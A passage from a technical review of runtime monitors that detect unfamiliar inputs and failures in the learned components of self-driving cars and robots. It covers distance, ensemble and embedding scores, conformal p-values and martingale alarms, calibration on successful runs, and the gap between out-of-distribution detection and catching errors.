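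D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

For a sky value a and a road value b, this works out as

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

Image A shows a very bright day, with features (2, 2). Its ordinary distance from the mean is 2.83, and D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2. Image B shows a slightly bright sky over a slightly dark road, with features (1, −1). Its ordinary distance is only 1.41, but D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1) / 0.19 = 20.

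B is half as far from the mean as A in ordinary distance but much more unusual. If the features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 12% of familiar images have a larger D² than A, while only one in 22,000 has a larger D² than B. Very bright days are uncommon but fit the pattern in the training data, whereas a bright sky over a dark road does not. A monitor that checked each feature against its own range would pass B, because both values are within one standard deviation of the mean.

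*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this distance to image classifiers. It computes a mean for each class and scores an image by its distance to the closest mean. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the usual version, in which all classes share a covariance matrix because there are typically too few images of each class to estimate separate ones. Preparing the score takes one pass through the training data, and scoring each new image takes only matrix arithmetic.

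The calculation assumes that each class forms a single, roughly oval cloud. If a class contains day and night images that form two separate clouds, the mean may lie in the empty space between them, and an unusual image that falls there will get a very low score.

### Neighbours and boxes

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the cloud. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a version in which the monitor measures the distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest features among the training images. With k = 10, for example, an image scores low only if at least ten training images are close to it. The method needs no training, but the monitor has to store the training features and search them for every new image. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected the method in 2020 because they considered storing the training data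 in a real vehicle infeasible.

*Box abstraction* takes less computation. Developers record the smallest and largest value that each feature takes on the training images, and these limits form a box with one dimension per feature. An image outside the box is considered unusual. A single big box usually includes large regions with no training images, and image B in the example above falls in one of them, so developers often cluster the training features and put a smaller box around each cluster. The output is often only "inside" or "outside", though the distance to the nearest box could serve as a graded score.

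Dario and colleagues built such a box monitor for their runway detector, using only the values from correct detections. It rejected about 11% of the ordinary test images. When they added heavy noise, the runway detector made errors on 82% of the images. The box monitor rejected only 13% of the noisy images, while a check of the four simple image properties rejected all of them.

All these feature scores share a weakness. If training has made the network insensitive to some aspect of an image, its features may hardly change when that aspect changes, and no distance measure can recover that information.

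### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same task, typically from different random starting weights. All of them process the same input, and the score is the variance of their outputs. If five networks estimate a distance as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres, the variance is 2. If rain changes their estimates to 30, 38, 44, 51 and 62, the variance rises to 120.

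The method suits the braking car because it works directly on numerical outputs and needs no classes. However, it multiplies the computation needed for training and operation by the number of networks. Five copies of the car's distance network would take about 20 milliseconds if run one after another, roughly the same as a VAE with five redrawings. That is practical for a small network, but much less so for one that already uses most of the car's computing power.

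Networks that learned from the same images may also make the same mistake. The variance is then tiny even though every answer is wrong.

### When the network is not a classifier

Dario and colleagues note that most of these detectors were designed for image classification and that very few exist for object detection. Softmax probability and energy cannot be applied to the braking car because its network outputs a single distance and has no classes. The Mahalanobis distance can be applied if developers replace the class means with one overall mean.

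An object detector outputs a list of objects, each with a position and a confidence. A monitor can score every object on that list, but not a pedestrian the detector has missed. This may be one reason the box monitor did so badly with noisy runway images, since it works with the values behind each detection and has nothing to check when there are no detections.

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so softmax and energy scores can be computed for each one, but the monitor has to combine all the pixel scores into a single score. A small obstacle can easily be missed because it covers far fewer pixels than the ordinary road around it.

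### Embeddings from large pretrained models

A newer approach takes the features from a separate network trained on a very large and varied set of images. Researchers call such a network a vision *foundation model* and its list of features for an image an *embedding*. The monitor's developers don't need access to the network that drives the car, which helps if another company owns it. The embedding may well also contain information that a network trained only to measure distances has discarded.

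Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested the idea with four families of foundation models. They computed embeddings for the training images of Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and modelled how densely the embeddings fill each region of the feature space. A new image in a sparse region counts as unusual. Their most successful density model was often a *normalising flow*, a network g that reversibly transforms the embeddings so that they follow a standard bell-shaped distribution N. The density at an embedding f is then

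p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J(f)|,

where the last factor, which comes from the derivatives of g, accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. The nonconformity score is −log p(f).

The benchmark compared this with older scores taken from a segmentation network. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

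| Score | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow on features from ordinary image classification | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Flow on Grounding DINO embeddings | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Energy did no better than guessing. GradNorm, a score based on the gradients used to train networks, was excellent for weather but useless for inserted objects. Grounding DINO, a foundation model that finds objects from written descriptions, did best throughout. The fourth row uses the same network design trained on ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, so the pretraining seems to explain much of the advantage with objects but little of it with rain. All the older scores came from one segmentation network,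 so the benchmark doesn't show that energy fails everywhere, but it does show that good results on classifiers are weak evidence of good results on street scenes.

Real rain was much harder to detect than synthetic rain. Keser and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The Grounding DINO monitors then accepted almost none of the images with synthetic rain but about 35% of those with real rain. The synthetic images had drops on the lens, while the real ones showed only rain in the scene. The best version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, still accepted 22% of the real rain images, and the best version of DINOv2, which learned from images alone, accepted 58%. Even the best monitor accepted 36% of the images with light synthetic fog.

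One possible explanation is that a model which recognises a street in any weather may give a rainy street nearly the same embedding as a dry one, which helps recognition but makes rain harder to detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) makes the general point that closeness between embeddings need not match the distinctions a monitor has to make. Developers also have to match the density model to the embedding. With Grounding DINO, comparing each image's embedding with the average gave an AUROC of 0.61 for inserted objects, while the flow gave 0.99.

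An embedding of the whole image also does not show where the problem is. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) therefore divides each image into 256 patches and compares their DINOv2 embeddings with those of stored patches from normal operation. Another version first finds the separate objects in the scene and averages the patch embeddings for each one.

### Finding strange objects on the road

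*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked eight detectors, most of which also use patches, on 1,850 simulated images from ten road scenes. About 15% of the images contained an out-of-place object. PatchCore, one of the eight, measures the distance from each patch to its nearest neighbours in a store of representative normal patches. PaDiM computes a separate Mahalanobis distance for each position in the image.

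Most detectors were good at picking out the images with a strange object. Using features from a medium-sized network, PaDiM reached an F1 score of 0.91, PatchCore 0.95 and a normalising flow 0.97. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and its maximum is 1. Genilotti and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test images, so a detector in service would probably do somewhat worse.

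Locating the object was much harder. PatchCore's average precision for individual pixels was only 0.02 with the same features. The best detector of that size, Dinomaly, reached 0.66. It works like an autoencoder but reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of the pixels. Genilotti and colleagues attribute PatchCore's weakness to its store, which does not record where in the image a patch came from. It is a little worrying that a detector can pick the right images while highlighting the wrong pixels, because with only ten scenes, some other difference between the images could be helping it.

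The benchmark also shows that storage no longer rules out the nearest-neighbour method, at least for a training set of this size. With MobileNet, a small network, PatchCore needed 38 megabytes of memory and 50 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel processor, and its F1 score was still 0.95. Memory and time depend heavily on the choice of network, however. PaDiM needed 13 megabytes and 45 milliseconds per image with MobileNet, but 3.9 gigabytes and 24 seconds with a larger network.

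Even Dinomaly tended to miss small or distant objects, and it sometimes made errors on curves in the road. Missing distant objects is a serious limitation for a fast car. In its successful run, the braking car covered about 96 metres before it stopped, so an alarm that comes only when the obstacle fills much of the image would probably come too late.

### Scores for robot control

Robots increasingly run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In its summary of existing methods, *VLA-Scope* (2026) still lists softmax probability, energy and distances to class features as the common OOD scores. Its own method trains classifiers to recognise seven predefined kinds of change in the input. Engineers can use them to see what has changed, but the classifiers are unlikely to identify a kind of change outside these seven.

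Other researchers apply the older distances to the embeddings inside these models. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) both use Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances as baselines for their own methods. In these versions, the score is high when an embedding is far from those of successful runs and close to those of failed ones, so computing it requires recordings of failures.

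*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Mahalanobis distance so that it needs no examples of failure. The models it monitors start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of planned movements, so the features change from one run to the next even if the camera image does not. The monitor removes this variation by always computing the features from the same noise. It then calculates a distance for each step of the plan and uses the largest as its score. Using the same mean and covariance for all steps worked less well, perhaps because the network uses different features to predict movements further ahead.

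Preparing the score took about an hour for one of the tasks, mostly to compute features for the training data. During operation, the complete monitor added 1 millisecond to one model's movement-planning time of 77 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds to another's 136. Seligmann and colleagues also tried two learned scores in place of the Mahalanobis distance, but neither did better on average and both needed additional training.

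Tests of the monitor covered six real-robot tasks, such as stacking blocks, with roughly 80 runs for each model and task. The distance score worked very well on some tasks and only moderately on others. It was most useful when a robot repeated the same action endlessly or fell back on default movements that did not fit the situation. A second score, which measures how much each new plan differs from the previous one where the two overlap, was better at catching jerky, erratic movement. The complete monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

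Both scores can stay low when a robot stops working or does something other than what it was told to do, because its features look familiar and its plans are consistent. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is doing the task, and they warn against relying on their monitor alone around people.

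## Turning scores into an alarm

The braking car's camera delivers 20 images a second, or 72,000 an hour. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images, it interrupts the car 720 times an hour, or once every five seconds. With a stricter threshold, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous frames. Most designers therefore have the monitor wait for several strange frames before it raises an alarm. This delays the alarm, and the car in the timing budget above had only about a second and a half between the first corrupted image and the last moment to brake.

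### From a score to a p-value

Most monitors of this kind use *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that judge a new example by comparing it with stored ones. The version for monitors is called *inductive conformal anomaly detection*. Before operation, developers compute the nonconformity scores s₁, …, s_n of the n ordinary images in the calibration set. During operation, the monitor computes the score s of each new image and then its *p-value*, the share of calibration scores that are at least as large:

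p = #{i : sᵢ ≥ s} / n.

If a new image scores 20, and 51 of 2,040 calibration images scored 20 or more, the new image's p-value is 51/2,040 = 0.025. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever p falls below a chosen level α, such as 0.01.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, this rule raises an alarm with probability at most about α. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it holds for any nonconformity score, even a useless one. A monitor that ignored the camera and gave every image a random score would satisfy it, but with α = 0.01 it would miss 99% of the dangerous frames.

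The guarantee is also an average over all ordinary images and all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. The false-alarm rate could be 0.1% at noon and 5% at dusk and still average 1%. The true rate also depends on which calibration images the developers happen to collect. With 2,040 independent images and α = 0.01, it will usually be between 0.6% and 1.4%.

A p-value of zero causes trouble in the next step. It occurs whenever a new image scores higher than every calibration image, which is just what heavy rain might produce. The usual correction counts the new image as one of the examples:

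p = (1 + #{i : sᵢ ≥ s}) / (n + 1).

With 2,040 calibration images, the smallest p-value the corrected formula can give is 1/2,041, or about 0.0005. The correction also removes a slight excess of false alarms. At α = 0.01, an ordinary image has a 1.03% chance of raising an alarm under the first formula and a 0.98% chance under the corrected one. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) also counts the new observation, and breaks ties at random so that p-values for ordinary observations are spread exactly evenly between 0 and 1.

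### Betting on small p-values

Some ordinary frames have small p-values by chance. A *martingale* test uses imaginary bets to check whether small p-values occur more often than chance would explain. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every frame that the p-value will be small. If the frames are ordinary and independent, the bets are fair and the capital doesn't tend to grow. Large winnings are therefore evidence that something has changed.

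Cai and Koutsoukos use the *power martingale*, which after N frames has the value

M^ε = ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly the monitor bets. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The bets are fair because the average of ε p^(ε−1) over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. The formula also shows why a p-value of zero breaks the test, since the capital becomes infinite after a single frame.

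Nobody knows the best ε in advance, so the *simple mixture martingale* averages over all of them:

M = ∫₀¹ M^ε dε.

If five frames all have a p-value of 0.01, M^ε is ε⁵ · 10^(10(1−ε)), and the integral is about 8,000. The table compares this with other groups of five frames.

| p-values of the five frames | Mixture martingale |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Four at 0.5, one at 0.01 | 0.9 |
| All 0.1 | 5 |
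| All 0.01 | 8,000 |

A single strange frame among ordinary ones is not enough to bring the capital back to 1. Five strange frames in a row are overwhelming evidence, but only if they are independent of one another.

Vovk and colleagues use Ville's inequality to choose the threshold. If the bets are fair, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. With a threshold of 100, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, which is a far stronger guarantee than a 1% false-alarm rate per frame.

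But the monitor's capital shrinks during normal operation. By the time it starts to rain, the monitor may have so little left that it needs a long winning streak to reach the threshold. The *cumulative-sum* rule, or CUSUM, deals with this by raising an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since its lowest point. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least c observations before a false alarm. For the braking car, an average of one hour between false alarms requires c = 72,000.

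The delay depends heavily on the nonconformity score. Vovk and colleagues tested these rules on wine data that switched suddenly from white wines, the ordinary examples, to red ones. The median delay was 27 to 29 wines, depending on the rule, when the score was the distance to the nearest training example. With the least suitable score, it was 562 to 721. Even 29 frames would take the braking car's camera almost a second and a half, which is all the time the car has.

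*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, 2017) notes that classical change detectors such as CUSUM are optimal only if one knows how the data will change. Conformal martingales do not need that knowledge, but they are not guaranteed to detect a change quickly.

### Two ways to collect evidence in a car

Cai and Koutsoukos adapted the martingale to each of their two detectors. The deep SVDD detector, which scores an image by its distance from a centre, gives one p-value per frame. It computes the mixture martingale M over a sliding window of the last N frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of M exceeds a threshold τ. Old frames drop out of the window, so a long period of normal driving cannot shrink M towards zero. However, Ville's inequality no longer applies to the whole drive, because the monitor in effect restarts the martingale with every frame.

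The autoencoder detector redraws each image N times and so gets N p-values from a single frame. It computes the martingale M_t for frame t from these values and adds up the evidence across frames with a cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_t − δ).

The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds τ. The constant δ offsets the ordinary level of log M_t, and the maximum keeps S_t from falling below zero. Suppose δ = 6 and τ = 156, one of the settings Cai and Koutsoukos tested. If log M_t is 4 in dry weather, S_t stays at zero. If rain raises log M_t to 30, S_t grows by 24 with each frame and passes 156 on the seventh frame, after about a third of a second.

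### Two hundred simulated drives

Cai and Koutsoukos trained both detectors on the 8,160 images used to train the distance network, and collected another 2,040 for calibration under the same light rain. They then simulated 200 approaches to a stationary vehicle, with the rain growing at a random rate in each. The rain stayed below the training limit of 20 in 108 approaches and exceeded it in the other 92. The table gives the results, with the delay measured from the moment the rain setting passed 20.

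| Detector | N | Thresholds | False alarms (of 108) | Misses (of 92) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 s |
| Autoencoder | 5 | δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 s |
| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 6, τ = 156 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s |
| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 10, τ = 106 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 s |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 16, τ = 250 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 s |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 s |
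| Deep SVDD | 5 | τ = 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 s |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | τ = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 s |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | τ = 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 s |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | τ = 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | τ = 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 s |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | τ = 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s |

These were very good results in 2020, and the longer window was faster with a similar number of false alarms. A delay of 0.66 seconds leaves the car more than 20 metres to spare in the earlier timing budget. The rain setting rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so it had typically reached 21 to 30 by the average alarm. The network may not yet have been making large errors at that point.

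However, if each approach lasts about seven seconds, like the successful run described earlier, the 108 ordinary ones add up to less than 13 minutes of driving, which is too little to distinguish a monitor with one false alarm an hour from one with none. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay under 25 frames, apparently on these same 200 approaches, so a fresh set would probably give somewhat worse results. Even when the average delay is short, a few delays can be long, and the long ones cause crashes.

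The two autoencoder settings with N = 20 were too slow for the car's camera. Cai and Koutsoukos still measured 65 milliseconds per frame on a newer processor in the 2022 version of the work. The results in the table also give little reason to use more than ten redrawings.

In Cai and Koutsoukos's painted-road experiment, the monitor raised an alarm in all 105 attacked drives. This experiment used a much smaller data set, with 506 training and 127 calibration images of unpainted roads at midday. The p-values in the attacked drive they plotted were almost zero, so this was an easy test. They don't report a false-alarm rate for unpainted roads, so we can learn little from the perfect detection rate about how selective the monitor was.

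The 2022 version also reports misses at thresholds chosen to give no false alarms in the rain test. At those thresholds, the detectors missed between zero and two of the 92 rainy approaches. A further test uses real images from a Ford data set, in which a network estimates changes in a car's heading. The training drive was cloudy and covered motorways, overpasses and bridges, while the unusual drive was sunny and residential. In 50 ordinary and 50 unusual episodes of 20 seconds each, no setting gave a false alarm and none missed more than one unusual episode. Average delays were 10 to 16 frames, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at the camera's seven images a second. Since the weather and the type of road changed together, the test does not show which change triggered the alarms.

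### Successive frames are not separate evidence

The guarantees above depend on *exchangeability*. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability, as with cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck. Video frames are not exchangeable, because each one looks almost the same as the one before, and shuffling them would visibly break that continuity.

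Suppose, for example, that 1% of ordinary frames have a p-value of 0.01, but that these frames arrive in groups of five, perhaps because a road sign stays in view for a quarter of a second. The martingale counts each group as five independent rare events and rises to 8,000. If the frames were independent, a group of five would produce such a value at most once in 8,000 times. Here it happens once in every hundred groups of five frames, or about every 25 seconds.

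Dependence between frames affects the single-frame guarantee less. If ordinary frames in operation have the same overall distribution as the calibration images, on average 1% of them will still fall below α = 0.01, although the 720 false alarms per hour will arrive in clusters. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) bounds the loss of accuracy for predictions calibrated on earlier points in the same series. The bound uses a "switch coefficient", which measures how much the joint distribution changes when blocks of the series are swapped. In the paper's example, where each error shares random influences with the previous t errors, the loss is proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration points. With dependence over ten frames and 2,040 calibration frames, t/n is only about 0.005.

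That is reassuring for a single frame, but it doesn't justify multiplying p-values across many frames. It also assumes that the series keeps behaving as it did during calibration.

Cai and Koutsoukos recognised the problem for the sliding window. In 2020 they argued that a short window could be treated as exchangeable if the camera was fast compared with changes in the scene. In 2022 they added a check of the *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely scores resemble those a few frames earlier. The average autocorrelation fell below 0.1 for scores more than nine frames apart, and they used a window of ten. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but neighbouring frames in that window are still strongly related.

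The 2020 paper argued that the autoencoder's redrawn images were exchangeable and that their p-values were therefore independent and evenly spread. The 2022 paper withdraws this claim because all N redrawings start from the same camera image, while each calibration score comes from a different one. Ten redrawings of a slightly odd image will probably all have small p-values. The martingale still rises when images are strange, but the thresholds must be set using trial runs rather than Ville's inequality.

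Shuffling the stored data does not solve the problem either. For the Ford experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos shuffled the images from a single drive and used four-fifths for training and the rest for calibration. Almost every calibration image therefore has a nearly identical image in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. This probably makes the calibration scores too low, so images from a new drive would seem more unusual than they are. Assigning each drive entirely to one set would avoid this.

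Other detectors take the order of the frames into account. *CODiT* (2022) scores short sequences by how much their response to changes in time, such as playing a clip backwards, differs from that of familiar sequences. It combines p-values from several separate detectors using Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling independent tests. This gives a guaranteed limit on false detections, and CODiT can detect events that look normal in every single frame. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) lists many newer conformal methods for time series, but most produce ranges for a forecast, and a monitor could use them only if it later received the true value.

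### Counting runs instead of frames

Robotics researchers have largely avoided the problem by calibrating on whole successful runs instead of individual frames. The frames within a run depend on one another, but separate runs of the same task can be exchangeable if they start under similar conditions. The guarantee then applies to whole runs.

The simplest version, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses, records only the highest score in each calibration run. It sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima and raises an alarm the first time a new run's score exceeds the threshold. With α = 0.05, at most 5% of successful runs should ever trigger a false alarm, no matter how many frames they contain.

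FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, lets the threshold change during the run. This helps because a robot's scores may be naturally higher while it grasps an object than while it moves its arm. Xu and colleagues divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. From one group they compute the average score μ_t at each time t, and a scale w_t for how much the scores vary. For each run in the other group they find the largest value of (score − μ_t) / w_t. If h is the 1 − α quantile of these largest values, the threshold is

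η_t = μ_t + h · w_t.

They tried several scores with this threshold, and the most consistent came from a relative of the normalising flows described earlier.

The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and two on real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.05. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs the monitor catches and the share of successful runs it leaves alone. Random guessing gives 50%. The best score in each case averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. If false alarms had stayed at exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean the monitor caught only 57% of failures.

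Calibration on successful runs limits only false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such a guarantee would also require calibration on failed runs. Those are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and a robot can fail in ways that nobody has recorded.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble. It scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its planned actions are, sums each score over a sliding window, and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. With single time steps instead of a window, FIPER flagged most successful runs. When Römer and colleagues summed another detector's scores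 from the start of the run, its alarms came very late, largely because failed runs last longer and so accumulate higher totals.

FIPER's best overall setting caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. It used a threshold calculated separately for each time step, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With a band similar to FAIL-Detect's, which the guarantee does cover, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. That 16% is still above the nominal limits of 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues averaged over, probably because the tests included successful runs under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size, and the guarantee applies only to runs like those in the calibration set. They also used the same runs to train the score and set the threshold, which breaks a condition of the proof, though they found this worked well in practice.

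Whole runs are much scarcer than frames. Römer and colleagues had 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor calibrated on 19 successful runs per task, with α = 0.05. Nineteen is the smallest number that can support a 5% limit on false alarms, because a twentieth run from the same source has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring highest. But the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With the highest of 19 scores as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate has roughly a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 10%. A limit of one false alarm in 1,000 runs would require at least 999 successful runs.

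The approach also works better for machines whose tasks have a clear beginning and end, such as folding a towel. For a car, developers might treat each approach to an obstacle as a run, but a long drive through changing weather has no natural unit, and they would have to choose one before they could say what a 5% limit means.

### When the calibration set goes out of date

Whole-run calibration can still fail when conditions change. Xu and colleagues saw this on the real robots after crumpling the towel and putting an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replacing a familiar towel with a green one. With thresholds from ordinary runs, some monitors flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of those successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Thresholds from successful runs in the new setting worked better, but setting them required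 collecting those runs first. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well when the camera moved by ten centimetres.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the threshold during operation instead. They designed it for prediction ranges, such as "the obstacle is between 38 and 42 metres away". After each prediction, the method checks whether the true value fell outside the range. If it did, err_t is 1, and otherwise 0. The method then updates the working error level α_t:

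α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the long-run error rate that the designer wants, and γ is a step size. An error lowers α_t and widens the next range, while a correct prediction raises α_t slightly and narrows the range. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any data, exchangeable or not. In tests on share prices, the method kept its error rate near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level failed badly.

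However, the guarantee only covers long-run averages. With α and α₁ at 0.01 and γ at 0.005, the bound takes about 19,900 steps to fall to one percentage point, which is more than 16 minutes for the braking car. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide. If α_t falls below zero, the range becomes infinite, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the controller no useful information.

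A more basic difficulty is that the update needs the true answer after every step. When the task is predicting share prices, that answer is available the next day, but the braking car never gets it.

Counting every alarm as an error and letting the method hold the alarm rate at 1% would be dangerous, because the method reacts the same way whether the monitor has become oversensitive or the road has become dangerous. If heavy rain triggers an alarm on every frame, then with the values above, α_t falls from 0.01 to below zero after three alarms, and the threshold becomes infinite. α_t then takes 97 silent frames, or almost five seconds, to climb back to zero, and by then the car would have hit the obstacle.

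Adaptation makes more sense between runs, when an operator can record whether the robot succeeded and whether the alarm was right. Xu and colleagues suggest that adjusting α during operation could improve FAIL-Detect, but they did not test it.

The alternative is to anticipate the changes. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a robot monitor. They claim only that these runs resemble future ones more closely than undisturbed runs do, not that they are exchangeable with them. The area under the curve of detections against false alarms rose from 0.26 to 0.38 in one test on a real robot arm and from 0.55 to 0.67 in another. These areas appear to cover only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reached, so a value below 0.5 does not mean the monitor did worse than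 guessing.

Measured by F1 score, the improved monitor beat a rule that always predicts failure for only one of the two robot controllers. For that controller, the monitor scored 0.81 and the rule scored 0.77. For the other, the added runs raised the monitor's score from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine threshold settings, but the rule scored 0.73 because that controller failed so often.

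## Whether an alarm means that the component is failing

Even a monitor that instantly flagged every unfamiliar input, and no familiar ones, would miss some of the learned component's errors and raise alarms while the component was working well. This is Guérin and colleagues' main objection to OOD detection. They regard unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for the real target, wrong outputs.

### What a perfect detector misses

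Guérin and colleagues tested this substitute on three standard image collections, two of small photographs and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new classes of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They used two networks for each pairing, which made 54 tests in total. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector by looking up each image's source.

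In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse with distortions and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

In the same work, for example, the classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 55.2% of images brightened by a factor of three. On 10,000 images of each kind, it would make 630 errors on the ordinary images and 4,480 on the bright ones. A perfect OOD detector would reject every bright image and so catch 88% of the errors, but the classifier would have been right on 55% of the rejected images.

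That calculation favors the detector because half the images are unfamiliar. If only one image in 100 is bright, 10,000 images produce about 624 errors on ordinary images and 45 on bright ones, so the perfect detector catches only 7% of all errors. A safety-critical network should make far fewer errors on ordinary images than this classifier does. Still, familiar inputs account for a larger share of the errors as unfamiliar inputs become rarer.

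"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span, because images have so many dimensions. Only the training images are unambiguously familiar, so anyone who builds a test set for OOD detectors has to decide which other images count as unfamiliar.

The choice of measure affects which monitor ranks highest. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in all 54 tests. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who picks a monitor from a ranking of OOD detectors may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

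The proposed remedy is mostly to keep the same detectors but score them by how many of the network's wrong outputs they reject. When fitting a monitor, developers can also leave out the training images that the network gets wrong, since those are poor examples of safe inputs. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught by a simple box monitor from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

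Other researchers use similar criteria. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions, wherever the inputs come from. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) define the inputs to detect by reference to the deployed model rather than a particular cause of shift. According to Hodge and colleagues, they found that no score was best across all data sets and models, but that the largest softmax probability did best overall.

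### The case for rejecting the unfamiliar

Scoring a monitor against errors requires inputs with known answers. Guérin and colleagues could measure accuracy on brightened images because they made them from labelled ones. No such figure exists for a kind of smoke or glare that nobody has recorded. There is no evidence that the network works in those conditions, so rejecting its output is prudent even if the output is right.

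Hodge and colleagues accept that autonomous systems can get through unfamiliar situations without harm. They also accept that the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, assumes a particular domain of operation, and that engineers cannot extend its guarantees beyond that domain. They criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe".

The argument for caution weakens once developers have tested the component in the unusual condition. If a network that estimates distance has proved accurate in moderate rain, those test results are better evidence than an alarm raised in moderate rain, yet the alarm overrides them. The argument also assumes that unfamiliar inputs are rare and that the fallback is safe. However, when an input belongs to a class that a classifier was not trained on, rejecting it never discards a correct output.

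So the two positions are largely compatible. A developer can reject unfamiliar inputs as a precaution and still report how many of the component's errors the monitor misses. The objection rules out presenting a high OOD detection rate as if it were a high rate of catching failures.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

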